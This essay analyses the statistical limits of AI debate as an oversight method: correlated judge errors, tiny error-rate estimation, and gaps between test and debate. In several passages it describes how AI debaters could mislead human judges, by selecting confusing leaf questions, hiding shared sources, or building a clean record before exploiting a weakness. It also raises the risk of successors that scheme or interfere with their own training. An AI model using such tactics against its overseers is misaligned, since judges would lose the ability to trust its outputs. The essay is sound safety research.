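If a debater finds a style of argument that misleads a judge about one piece of evidence, the same style may mislead her about the next. The usual way to stabilize a fragile argument is to gather several pieces of evidence for each leaf question and take a majority vote, but the vote offers little protection if errors on the pieces tend to occur together.

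### How the majority vote works

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' construction, the answer to the leaf question is the one that most of the backup questions support, and the rest of the argument stays the same.

Suppose there are 25 backup questions and judges answer each one correctly 80% of the time (all numbers in the examples below are illustrative). If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.04% of the time. If accuracy on every question falls to 75%, that rate rises to only 0.34%, so the step is stable.

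When someone relies on the vote, the soundness guarantee covers the majority's answer, which may not be the truth, so they need independence for safety as well as for completeness. In the payment example, if most of the evidence takes its times from one faulty clock, the majority verdict may be that the program recorded a payment's ID before it contacted the card network, even though it didn't. An estimator who tells the truth then loses to a prover who defends the majority's answer.

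Voting also can't correct a mistake made before anyone gathers evidence. *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, predicts that most real arguments will have at least one unstable step, such as defining what a question means. If that step is wrong, all the evidence gathered afterward may address the wrong question.

### Counting errors that occur together

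The proof requires each backup question to be reliable whatever the verdicts on the others were. Asking the judge more questions can't establish this, because 25 matching verdicts look the same whether they are all correct or all share a mistake. An experimenter who has reference answers can tell these cases apart.

Suppose judges assess two pieces of evidence for each of 500 false claims, and make 100 errors on each piece. If the errors were independent, both verdicts would be wrong on about 20 claims. Suppose both are wrong on 36. With p as the error rate on one piece, the error correlation is

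r = (P(both wrong) − p²) / (p(1 − p)) = (0.072 − 0.04) / 0.16 = 0.2

These judges are 80% accurate on each piece, but only 64% accurate on one piece when they are wrong about the other. This fails even the weaker version of the condition, which requires only 2/3 accuracy. If each claim has its own error rate, drawn from a beta distribution (a standard curve for proportions), the chance of another error rises to 47% after two errors and 60% after four.

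The experimenter should analyse false claims separately from true ones, because errors on false claims lead a debate to accept something untrue, while errors on true claims mainly reduce completeness.

Three correlations are worth measuring:

- between different judges assessing the same piece of evidence, which limits what a larger panel can achieve
- between one judge's errors on unrelated claims, which shows whether some judges are worse than others throughout
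- between errors on different pieces of evidence for the same claim, which determines how well the majority vote works

To find out where the dependence comes from, the experimenter can have one judge assess all the evidence for some claims, and have a different judge assess each piece for other claims. If r falls from 0.2 to 0.05 when the judges differ, most of the dependence comes from judges' habits rather than shared sources. Those habits still matter if one judge will answer every question. In the formal construction, a single randomly drawn version of the judge does this, and a model that stands in for people would do the same.

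AISI says that human judges' biases are highly correlated across judges and over time, but gives no figures. The fingerprint results suggest that the correlation varies, since a second examiner would have repeated only about a fifth of the first examiner's wrong exclusions.

### How much correlated evidence is worth

When n verdicts all have the same error rate and every pair has correlation r, the variance of their average is 1 + (n − 1)r times what it would be if they were independent. They are therefore worth

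n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent verdicts. For 25 pieces of evidence and r = 0.2, this is 25/5.8, or about 4.3. More evidence hardly helps, because the number can never exceed 1/r, here 5.

This effective number describes the spread of the average, but it doesn't determine how often the majority is wrong, which also depends on how the errors cluster. In the table below, each of 25 pieces of evidence is wrong 20% of the time.

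| Pattern of errors | r | Effective number | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 25 | 0.04% |
| 13 pieces fail together on 1 claim in 18; 4 or 5 fail on every other claim | 0 | 25 | 5.6% |
| All fail on 1 claim in 21; otherwise independent | 0.2 | 4.3 | 4.8% |
| Error rate varies between claims (beta distribution) | 0.2 | 4.3 | 9.2% |
| All fail together or not at all | 1 | 1 | 20% |
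| 13 fail together or none do | 0.38 | 2.5 | 38% |

If the pieces of evidence that fail are chosen at random for each claim, no two pieces in the second row have correlated errors, but the majority vote is still wrong 150 times as often as it would be with independent errors. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that groups of research papers can likewise depend on one another even when no two of them are correlated. An experimenter should also take the majority vote on each claim, then, and count how often it is wrong. With 500 claims, the majority would be wrong less than once on average under the independent pattern, about 28 times under the second row's pattern and about 46 times under the beta pattern.

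The last row of the table shows that if bare majorities fail together, the vote is wrong almost twice as often as a single piece of evidence. The forum note *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction* is therefore wrong to present a shared blind spot, in which everything fails together, as the worst case. The note is right that a small correlation can waste a great deal of evidence, since at r = 0.01 any amount of evidence is worth at most 100 independent pieces. The note invites readers to look for holes and does not claim to have found an error in the theorem or a new problem.

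The note also suggests a partial defence, which is to estimate r from many past debates with the same prover and calculate the highest failure rate that r allows. For a large number of votes, the one-sided Chebyshev inequality the note uses gives a limit of

r·p(1 − p) / (r·p(1 − p) + (1/2 − p)²)

If the error rate p and the correlation r are both 0.2, the majority could be wrong up to 26% of the time, however much evidence there is. A protocol could reject votes for which this limit is too high. Even small correlations are detectable if each claim has enough pieces of evidence. With 25 pieces, each claim has 300 pairs, so about 130 claims would put a correlation of 0.01 two standard errors above zero. However, as acknowledged in the note, a patient prover could build up a clean record before exploiting a shared weakness.

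### When the shared assumption is hidden

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* gives an example in which an AI agent writes ten papers, each with evidence that its successor isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). If all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, they provide much less assurance than ten independent papers.

Suppose the successor has a 50% chance of scheming, and that a paper finds favourable evidence 80% of the time if it isn't scheming and 40% of the time if it is. Ten independent favourable papers reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory they all accept is wrong, in which case all ten papers come out favourable whether or not the successor is scheming. The probability of scheming is then about 34%, even if no paper contains any other mistake.

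*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* attributes dependence between errors to three causes: agents share training and data, human reviewers share biases, and research shares methods and assumptions. Errors can also become dependent suddenly. If a new model learns to interfere with its own training, all the papers that ruled this out will be wrong at the same time, so a correlation measured on older models may be too low for newer ones.

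The same paper argues that existing oversight protocols can't properly recombine subtasks whose uncertainties are correlated. One response is to rely on a few key papers, which simplifies the problem but requires trust in whoever selects them. Another is to map the dependencies in a Bayesian network, a diagram of which uncertainties affect which others. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest debating the dependencies, but that works only if human judges can recognise dependent evidence.

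### Can people recognise dependent evidence?

Psychologists and economists use the term "correlation neglect" for the failure to allow for shared sources. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested for it by asking people to estimate the number of items in a container. In one task, four computers produced estimates of 12, 9, 10 and 0. One group saw these four numbers, while another saw the first computer's 12 and the average of that 12 with each of the other estimates (10.5, 11 and 6).

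Both groups had the same information, because anyone could work back from the averages to the original estimates. The best answer was 7.75, and someone who simply averaged the second set of numbers would answer 9.88. The median answers were 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. The groups differed significantly in nine of ten such tasks, even though everyone had passed a quiz on how the computers produced the numbers.

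Most people either corrected for the repetition fully or ignored it almost completely. Tripling the payment for accuracy made them spend longer on the tasks but didn't reduce the bias. Enke and Zimmermann's appendix gives a median of 0.68 for the main experiment, on a scale from 0 (full correction) to 1 (complete neglect). The median was only 0.24 in a similar version that let people start when they were ready, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

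The bias disappeared when people saw only two numbers. It returned when they saw four numbers based on the same two estimates, although the calculation was no harder. It shrank when people alternated between tasks with and without a shared source, which drew their attention to the difference. A judge might therefore notice a shared source when there are two pieces of evidence but not when there are 25.

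In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) used evidence closer to what a debate judge would see. In their first experiment, 240 people read articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. One group read four favourable articles citing four different experts and one unfavourable article. A second group read the same mix, but all four favourable articles cited the same expert. A third group read one article on each side.

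People who read four articles citing four experts were 15 points more confident, on a 100-point scale, that the economy would improve than people who read one article on each side. When all four articles cited the same expert, the difference was 13 points. Most participants could identify the sources afterwards, so forgetting doesn't explain the result. The result was similar when the articles were student essays, so it probably wasn't due to readers reasonably assuming that several journalists had checked the expert's credentials.

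In another experiment by Yousif and colleagues, half the participants said beforehand that articles with different sources would be more believable. Among these participants, four sources raised confidence by 20 points and one repeated source raised it by 14. The difference was not significant, but the sample was small and the data are compatible with a difference of up to about 15 points, so these participants may have partly corrected for the repetition.

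People did much better with reports of a bear on a school campus. Several reports raised confidence by 23 points when they came from different witnesses, but by only 4 when they came from one witness. This suggests that judges may find it easier to notice that two logs come from the same test run than that two research arguments share an assumption.

Some evidence also suggests that people are cautious when a correlation is uncertain. *Correlation Concern* (2021) cites an experiment by Epstein and Halevy in which participants were told that the correlation between two events was uncertain. Most participants' choices didn't fit any single estimate of the correlation, and most of those participants liked bets that didn't depend on it at least as much as bets that did. People may therefore handle dependence better when they are told it is uncertain.

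A debater has reason to conceal correlation between pieces of evidence. According to *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), Levy and colleagues proved in 2022 that someone who controls the evidence can lead a person with correlation neglect, who treats correlated signals as independent, to almost any belief by sending many suitably correlated signals. The judge's own knowledge can also overlap with the evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who treats an AI system's information as independent of her own and so counts the shared part twice.

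### Testing the judges

An experimenter can adapt these designs by writing two versions of each set of evidence with the same facts and length, one with separate sources and one with a common source. Different judges see each version and give the probability that the claim is true. The experimenter also asks the judges, "If the first piece of evidence is misleading, how likely is it that the second is too?" With the error rates in the earlier example, the right answer is 36%, but a judge who assumes independence would say 20%.

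The test needs the sets with separate sources, because a judge who distrusted all repeated evidence would do well on the other sets. The number of pieces should also vary, since people in the container experiment managed two numbers but not four.

The participants in both sets of experiments could see where the information came from. A debate study should state the common source in some items, leave it for the judge to discover in others, and have the opponent point it out in the rest. If judges account for the common source only when the opponent points it out, the protocol has to let the opponent do so. Prover-estimator debate has no counterarguments, so the estimator can express doubt only through the probabilities it assigns.

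If judges still can't recognise dependence, the debate's designer can ignore some of the evidence. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (2021) shows that this can be the best policy when nobody knows how sources are correlated and the worst case matters most. The designer could count all the evidence from one source, method or model as a single piece of evidence. Some true claims would then have too little evidence to support a stable argument, and the debate would leave them unresolved.

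## Estimating very small error rates from limited samples

Besides independence, s-supportedness requires that each piece of evidence almost never mislead. In the 2025 version of their paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow an error probability of at most ε/4n, where n is the length of the question in bits. With ε = 0.1 and n = 100, this is 0.00025, or one wrong answer in 4,000. The limit would usually be stricter for real questions, because 100 bits hold only about a dozen characters of text.

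### How many judgments it takes

Suppose judges are wrong with probability p on each question, independently. The chance that N judgments contain no errors is (1 − p)^N. If this is below 5% and the experimenter sees no errors, she can rule out that value of p with 95% confidence. Setting the chance equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the exact upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so the bound is about 3/N. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming a death rate of zero for keyhole operations. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can rule out only death rates above about 3%.

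For p = 0.00025, the exact formula gives N = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99975, or 11,982, so the experimenter needs about 12,000 judgments with no mistakes. If she sees mistakes, the exact binomial bound is the value of p at which the chance of seeing that many or fewer is 5%.

| Errors observed | Judgments needed to show an error rate below 0.00025 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12,000 |
| 1 | 19,000 |
| 2 | 25,200 |
| 3 | 31,000 |
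| 6 | 47,400 |

Good judges will often fail the smallest study. If their true error rate is 1 in 10,000, well within the limit, they have only a 30% chance of answering 12,000 questions without a mistake. To give them an 80% chance of passing, the experimenter should plan for about 47,000 judgments and allow up to six errors.

### Using less accurate judges

If the argument has more backup questions, judges need only 2/3 accuracy, and eight correct answers in a row are enough to show that they exceed it. A majority vote over about 100 independent pieces of evidence, each right 2/3 of the time, is wrong less than once in 4,000 claims.

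This reduces the sample needed only if there are other reasons to believe the errors are independent. If all 100 pieces of evidence fail together on one claim in 4,000, those failures alone reach the allowed error rate. Ruling that out by direct testing would take about 12,000 claims, each with 100 pieces of evidence.

In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a corrected version of the paper because the original definition of stability had caused an error in the main theorem. The new definition uses each subclaim's overall probability of being wrong, not its probability given the earlier answers. If this overall probability is at most ε for every subclaim, the definition requires the conclusion to have at most a ρε probability of being wrong, however the subclaims' errors are correlated. The old theorem used ρ = 1/2, but under the new definition ρ is at least 1 for any step whose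 answer can change, so errors can grow from one level to the next.

The corrected version drops s-supportedness, but small error rates still matter. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give ρ = 4 for a majority rule when two thirds of the studies agree. If all five levels of an argument have ρ = 4, the conclusion's error probability can be up to 1,024 (4^5) times the error probability on a leaf question. To guarantee that the conclusion is wrong less than 10% of the time, judges would have to err less than once in about 10,000 leaf questions, and a study would need about 30,000 error-free judgments to show that they do. If ten subclaims must all hold at every level, as in the payment argument, the multiplier is 100,000.

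### Errors that cluster

The rule of three assumes independent judgments, but studies usually ask each judge many questions and put each question to many judges. Suppose 40 judges answer 300 questions each, and errors by the same judge have a correlation of 0.01 with each other (the numbers in this and the later examples about judges are illustrative). The 12,000 judgments are then equivalent to about 3,000 independent ones, by the formula for the effective number of verdicts, and the upper bound on the error rate rises from 0.025% to 0.1%.

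Reusing questions can make the estimate even less precise. If 30 judges answer each of 400 questions, the study again has 12,000 judgments, but only 400 questions. Even if no judge makes an error, up to 3/400 of all questions, or 0.75%, could mislead nearly everyone. A study of systematic error therefore needs about 12,000 different questions to reach the 0.025% limit, and putting each question to one judge would be better than putting a few questions to many.

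The study also needs enough judges to include the careless ones. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* describes a test in which 173 examiners made 8,640 comparisons of bullets and cartridge cases. About 80% of the examiners made no false matches or false exclusions, and a few examiners made most of the errors. If one judge in 20 is wrong 2% of the time and the others are never wrong, the average error rate is 0.1%. A study that recruits ten judges has a 60% chance of including no careless judges.

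### Mistakes in the reference answers

When judges and the reference answers make independent errors on yes-or-no questions, the rate at which they disagree is

p + k − 2pk

where p is the judges' error rate and k is the error rate of the reference answers. If k is 1%, perfect judges will disagree with the reference answers on 1% of questions, and judges with a 0.1% error rate will disagree on 1.1%. In 12,000 judgments this is a difference between 120 and 132 disagreements, which is about the size of ordinary chance variation. Subtracting k would help only if the experimenter knew it to within a few hundredths of a percentage point.

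The experimenter could instead ask specialists to recheck every disagreement. This would remove most of the judges' apparent errors, but it wouldn't find questions on which the judges and the reference answers are wrong in the same way. To find those, the specialists would also have to recheck a random sample of the agreements. They would need to recheck about 12,000 agreements and find no mistakes to show that fewer than one in 4,000 is wrong.

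For this reason, tests of very low error rates are most practical when a machine can produce the reference answers. Even then, someone has to confirm that the question the judge was asked matches what the machine checked.

### Lessons from fingerprint studies

Forensic scientists have tried to measure small error rates in human judgment. In a typical "black-box" study, examiners compare pairs of samples without knowing which pairs have the same source, and researchers who do know count the mistakes. *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, identified only two studies of crime-scene fingerprints that were properly designed to measure accuracy: one from the FBI Laboratory, published in 2011, and one completed in Miami-Dade County in 2014.

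| Study | False matches among conclusive answers | Observed rate | Upper 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | 6 of 3,628 | 0.17% | 0.33% |
| Miami-Dade | 42 of 995 | 4.2% | 5.4% |
| Miami-Dade, without possible clerical errors | 7 of 960 | 0.7% | 1.4% |

PCAST used one-sided bounds because the main danger is underestimating the error rate. It advised that a reliable method's false positive rate should certainly be below 5%, and perhaps much lower, depending on its use. The 0.025% limit for debate evidence is 200 times stricter than 5%. The FBI examiners' observed rate is about seven times the debate limit, so a larger study that found the same rate would only have confirmed that they didn't meet it.

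The last two rows of the table show how much the estimate depends on whether clerical errors are counted. Someone studying whether experts can tell fingerprints apart has some reason to leave out cases in which an examiner may have recorded the wrong answer. A designer of debate training has much less reason to do so, because a verdict entered by mistake rewards the wrong debater just as a misjudgment would. The designer should leave out such errors only if the real procedure would also catch them.

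Fingerprint examiners can also answer "inconclusive", and researchers disagree about how to count these answers. PCAST excludes them when calculating error rates. It gives the extreme example of a method that produces 990 inconclusive results, ten false matches and no correct answers. Dividing by all 1,000 results gives an error rate of 1%, although every conclusive answer was wrong. In the Miami-Dade study, the false positive rate was 3.0% with inconclusive answers included in the total and 4.2% without them.

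Kori Khan and Alicia Carriquiry report in *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies* (2023) that most black-box studies count inconclusive answers as correct. In a palm-print study they reanalysed, examiners called the comparison inconclusive or the print unusable in about 35% of the 12,279 responses. When one examiner called a comparison inconclusive, another examiner reached a decision on the same comparison 61% of the time, so the difficulty was often specific to the examiner.

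Many examiners had also left questions unanswered. Khan and Carriquiry show that an error rate reported as 0.4% could be at least 8.4% in models that allow for unanswered questions, and over 28% if inconclusive answers also count as missing. These figures depend on assumptions about the missing answers, and Khan and Carriquiry say their models don't solve the problem. They want researchers to release more information about the examiners and the items.

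Even a few missing answers matter when the limit is one error in 4,000. If judges skip three of 12,000 questions and would have got all three wrong, the upper bound on the error rate rises from 0.025% to 0.065%. A designer should decide before the study what an "unsure" answer would do in a real debate. If it would end the debate without rewarding either side, it reduces completeness, and the experimenter can report it separately from errors. If the judge must always choose, participants should have to choose too, perhaps after saying that they are unsure.

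### Rare flaws and lapses of attention

If false claims are rarer in training than in a test, judges may be less vigilant in training. Research on visual search supports this worry. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images resembling airport baggage scans. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

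Later research suggests that this happens partly because people shift their threshold for answering "yes". When "yes" is rarely correct, they require more evidence before saying it, so they miss more targets and raise fewer false alarms. Their thresholds can therefore differ between a test and real work. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* notes that researchers know little about how forensic examiners set their thresholds in real cases.

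The effect could be smaller on leaf questions, since reading twenty lines of code is different from scanning an image. An experimenter can measure it by showing the same flawed items to different groups of judges, with those items making up 50% of what one group sees, 10% for another and 1% for a third.

Testing judges at realistic flaw rates requires many questions. The limit in s-supportedness applies to false claims as well as true ones, so judges may miss at most one flaw in 4,000. Evidence that they meet this limit requires about 12,000 flawed items with no misses. If only 1% of items are flawed, judges have to answer 1.2 million questions. A single error rate for all items would hide a high rate of missed flaws. If 1% of items were flawed, judges who missed 30% of the flaws but made no other mistakes would be wrong on only 0.3% of items.

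A model that imitates the judges could avoid some of this loss of vigilance. If designers train it on verdicts from sessions in which half the claims were false, it may learn to judge as attentive judges do, and continue to do so when false claims are rare. The designers would still have to check this, because the model might learn that half of all claims are flawed and so reject many true ones.

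Judges also make mistakes that have nothing to do with the question. A judge who loses concentration on one question in 200 and guesses will be wrong on 0.25% of all questions, which is ten times the limit. Since these slips are mostly random, taking the majority verdict of three judges would reduce errors from this cause to about 0.002%. The FBI researchers found that an independent second examination would have caught all the false matches in their study. But an experimenter who relies on a panel has to test the panel, and 12,000 error-free panel verdicts would require 36,000 individual ones.

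Experimenters often add a few very easy questions and exclude participants who get them wrong. The resulting error rate describes only attentive judges, and it applies to debate training only if the training procedure excludes inattentive judges in the same way.

### Sampling the risky questions

An experimenter who knows which questions are likely to produce errors can sample them more heavily. Suppose judges make mistakes only on retry code, which accounts for 1% of leaf questions. The overall error rate is then below 0.025% if the error rate on retry code is below 2.5%, and about 120 error-free judgments on retry code would establish that. The sample can be this small only because we assumed that judges make no mistakes on the other 99% of questions. Testing that assumption would bring the total back to about 12,000 judgments.

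Dividing questions into groups can also make a good result look worse than it is. If an experimenter tests 20 equally common kinds of question 600 times each and finds no errors, the rule of three gives a bound of 0.5% for each kind. Averaging the 20 bounds gives 0.5% overall, but applying the rule to all 12,000 judgments together gives 0.025%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that rule-of-three bounds are conservative and that combining them like this makes the result more so.

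Importance sampling is a more general method. The experimenter draws test questions from a mix that contains more errors and weights each one by its probability in the original mix divided by its probability in the test. If questions about retry code make up 1% of the original mix and half of the test, each of them gets a weight of 0.02 and every other question gets a weight of 1.98.

Suppose a test of 1,000 questions finds ten errors on retry code and none elsewhere. The estimated error rate is 10 × 0.02 / 1,000, or 0.02%, which is just within the limit. But a single error on any other question would add about 0.2 percentage points, which is eight times the limit. The method is therefore precise for errors that the experimenter expected but very imprecise for any others.

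A model of the judges could help choose the test questions by predicting which ones people will get wrong. People would still supply the answers, so with correct weights the model's mistakes wouldn't bias the estimate. But they would make it less precise, because errors the model didn't predict would carry large weights. Drawing half the test questions from the original mix would cap every weight at 2.

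### Harder questions and prior beliefs

Another option is to test judges on harder questions, where errors are common, and extrapolate to ordinary questions. Suppose judges are wrong on 16% of questions covering 320 lines of code, 4% of those covering 160 lines and 1% of those covering 80 lines. Halving the length divides the error rate by four, which suggests a rate of about 0.06% for 20 lines.

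With 500 judgments at each length, the 95% interval for this prediction runs from about 0.02% to 0.23%. A direct test with the same 1,500 judgments would produce only about one error on average, so extrapolation gives a better estimate, but not one precise enough to show that the error rate is within the 0.025% limit. The interval also assumes that the pattern continues. Lapses of attention probably don't become four times rarer when the code is half as long, so the true error rate may level off well above the prediction.

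The experimenter also needs a measure of difficulty that predicts people's mistakes. *Forensic Comparison and Matching of Fingerprints* uses measurements of fingerprint images for this purpose. Code length is easier to measure, but a short piece of code with a misleading comment could be harder to judge than a long one.

Bayesian methods combine the data with the experimenter's prior beliefs about the error rate. With a uniform prior, which treats all error rates as equally likely, the 95% upper bound after N error-free judgments is again about 3/N. With the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice that assumes little, it is about 1.9/N. PCAST accepts both the exact method and the Jeffreys method, which give upper bounds of 3.0% and 1.9% for no errors in 100 trials. Using the Jeffreys method would reduce the required sample from 12,000 judgments to about 7,700 without any new information about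 the judges. When there are no errors to count, the result therefore depends considerably on which reasonable prior the experimenter chooses.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* considers priors that contain information about the error rate. If a test required 12,000 error-free judgments, a prior equivalent to 9,000 would leave only 3,000 to collect, but three quarters of the evidence would come from the prior. An experimenter might base the prior on programmers' record in ordinary code review, but that record comes from the natural distribution, not the induced one.

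### Methods for rare outputs of language models

AI developers have a similar problem, because a model that behaves badly once in a million queries will usually look safe in a test of 10,000. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares two kinds of solution. Importance sampling favours inputs that make the rare output more likely, then corrects the estimate for that bias. The other kind extrapolates from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs to estimate how likely the rare output is.

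On two small models, the importance sampling methods had average error scores between 2.2 and 3.3, where lower is better. The better extrapolation method scored 3.8 and 4.9, and a constant guess scored over 6. But *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that importance sampling often finds no input that produces the rarest outputs, and then estimates their probability as zero. Importance sampling also requires the exact probability of each input. Extrapolation treats parts of the model's activity as independent when they are only uncorrelated, which mainly leads to overestimates.

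These methods require a kind of access that researchers don't have to human judges. A researcher can calculate how a small change to each word would affect a language model's output, but can't do this for a person. A researcher can also run a model on millions of inputs, or repeat a question without the first run affecting the second, whereas a person would get tired and might remember the question.

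Other researchers forecast risk from the worst queries in a test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each test query is to produce a bad output. They then use extreme-value theory, the statistics of maximums, to forecast the highest probability among a much larger number of queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) gives the chance that at least one of n new queries has a risk above some threshold τ as

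1 − P(risk ≤ τ)^n

The test used 25 paraphrases of each of 309 queries, for a total of 7,725 queries. The researchers used 30% of these to forecast the risk on the rest.

An experimenter can't measure such small probabilities for people, because each extra answer to a question takes another judge. With 100 judges per question, she can't distinguish a question that misleads one person in 1,000 from one that misleads nobody. She could still apply the idea to larger probabilities. Suppose more than 10% of judges err on 8% of questions, more than 20% err on 2%, and more than 30% err on 0.5%. If the share of questions keeps falling by a factor of four with each 10-point increase, more than half the judges will err on about 0.03% of questions. By the formula above, 10,000 new questions would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of those.

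This forecast would fail if the questions that mislead nearly everyone form a separate group. For example, questions about retry code could fool most programmers even if all the other questions followed the pattern, and a sample without retry code would not reveal this.

Jones and colleagues hope past queries will be representative for many risks, and suggest updating forecasts as new queries arrive. A debate project could do the same by having specialists check randomly chosen verdicts throughout training. At 50 verdicts a day, checking 12,000 would take 240 days, and the earliest checks might be out of date by then.

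## Whether average-case tests can support worst-case guarantees

Even a precisely measured error rate is an average over the questions the study sampled. Debaters can send judges a different mix of questions, and a developer may depend on the answer to one particular question.

### What the theorems guarantee

The guarantees for prover-estimator debate are also averages. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2025 theorem gives an accuracy of more than 1 − 4ε, averaged over starting questions drawn from a distribution μ. With ε = 0.01, nearly 400 of 10,000 questions could have wrong answers, and the theorem doesn't restrict which ones, so they could include the one question on which a wrong answer does serious harm.

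Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the payoffs give debaters an incentive to answer correctly overall. They list as a limitation that they don't prove the judge can tell which debater is correct on every question. The payoff from a single debate correlates imperfectly with the truth. They believe that an average-case analysis is necessary, but leave open how to make that belief precise.

The theorem also assumes that the answers to leaf questions are correct. Anyone who applies it to human judges therefore needs to know how often people are wrong on the leaf questions that debates reach. The debaters influence which questions those are.

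### From tested questions to debated ones

Let T(x) be the probability that a test draws leaf question x, and D(x) the probability that a debate ends with it. Let C be the largest value of D(x)/T(x) over all questions. If ε is the judges' error rate in the test, then, adding up over the questions they get wrong,

error rate in debates = Σ D(x) ≤ C · Σ T(x) = Cε

With ε = 0.1% and C = 500, judges could be wrong in up to 50% of debates. The error rate reaches that limit if debaters make every question that judges get wrong 500 times as common. Once C reaches 1,000, the bound is 100% and the test result provides no assurance. The numbers in this and the later examples about judges and debaters are illustrative.

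Debaters can easily reach such ratios. Suppose ten features of a question, such as a misleading comment in the code, each appear in half of the test questions, independently of one another. A debater who always sends questions with all ten features makes those questions 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as common as they were in the test. If debaters ask a question that could never have appeared in the test, C is infinite.

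Sorting questions into broad kinds can hide how much more common some questions are in debates than in the test. If questions about retry code make up 1% of the test and half of the debates, then as a group they are 50 times as common in the debates. But if debaters send judges only the most confusing tenth of these questions, each of those is 500 times as common.

The risk is also easy to see by counting a debater's options. Suppose a debater can choose among 10,000 candidate questions, drawn independently from the test distribution, and judges are wrong on 0.1% of them. The chance that at least one candidate misleads the judges is

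1 − 0.999^10,000 = 0.99995

If judges erred on one question in 1,000, about 700 candidates would be enough for an even chance of at least one error. To keep that chance below 5% with 10,000 candidates, judges could err on only about one question in 195,000. By the rule of three, a study would need nearly 600,000 error-free judgments to show that their error rate is that low.

A debater in a real debate has a harder task, because the candidate questions must all bear on the claim and will resemble one another. He also has to recognise which ones mislead people. Suppose he flags half of the questions that judges get wrong and 1% of the others. Among 10,000 candidates, he flags about 5 misleading questions and 100 harmless ones, so judges get about 5% of the flagged questions wrong, which is still nearly 50 times the error rate in the study. Training could teach a debater to do this unintentionally,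 because winning on a misjudged question earns a reward, which makes similar questions more likely in later debates.

### How much pressure AI debaters might exert

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders, including 56 elite competitive debaters, in 18,978 text conversations. Four of the debaters were world champions. These debaters chose the policy questions and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. On a 100-point scale, they moved people's opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI systems moved them another 4.6 points. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group of persuaders.

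The AI systems were general-purpose models following a prompt. A debater trained to win over a particular kind of judge might be even more persuasive.

The results on accuracy are more worrying for debate than the size of the effect. Across 13 experimental conditions, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion (R² = 0.89) better than the number of accurate claims did (R² = 0.75). This is a correlation between averages, so it doesn't prove that adding claims persuades people. The share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). If debate judges are no better than these participants at noticing false claims, a debater with a false case loses little by making many of them.

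However, these people were giving opinions on policy, and no opponent challenged the persuader. A judge of a leaf question has a much narrower task. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, its advantage over specially coached debaters disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). A protocol that shows the judge one short subclaim may therefore remove much of a debater's persuasive advantage, but the debater can still choose the subclaim. Most of the change in opinion had faded five to ten months later, but that wouldn't help in debate, where the judge rules immediately.

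### Functions that can correct their own errors

For some mathematical functions, a program that is right on most inputs can be used to compute the right answer on every input. Rubinfeld, Luby and Blum developed this method in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems* (1994). It relies on random self-reducibility, which means that a function's value at any input can be computed from its values at other inputs, each random on its own. Goldwasser and Micali first defined this property in 1984, according to *Learning Randomized Reductions* (2024).

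Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, illustrates the method with remainders. The remainder function is linear, meaning that the remainder of a sum equals the sum of the remainders, after subtracting the divisor if necessary. Suppose a program gives the wrong remainder for 0.1% of numbers, always the same ones, and 100 divided by 7 is one of its mistakes. The corrector works as follows:

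1. Pick a random number x₁ from a large range and set x₂ = 100 − x₁, wrapping around at the ends of the range.
2. Ask the program for the remainders of x₁ and x₂, and add them.
3. Repeat with new random numbers and take the most common answer.

If x₁ is 38, then x₂ is 62. Their remainders are 3 and 6, which add up to 9. Subtracting 7 leaves 2, the correct remainder for 100, even though the program can't compute it directly.

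Each of x₁ and x₂ is equally likely to be any number in the range, so the program gets each wrong 0.1% of the time, and the sum of its two answers is wrong at most 0.2% of the time. The majority result from three such sums is wrong at most about once in 83,000 attempts. This bound holds for every starting number, including those the program always gets wrong. An adversary gains nothing by choosing the starting number, because the corrector replaces it with random ones.

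Testing the program doesn't require reference answers either. A tester can pick random x and y and check whether the program's outputs for x and y add up to its output for x + y. A program that always outputs 0 would pass, just as a judge who makes the same mistake on every version of a question passes a consistency test. Warmbrand therefore adds a check that increasing a number by 1 increases its remainder by 1 (or returns it to 0), which works because the rule for remainders is known in advance.

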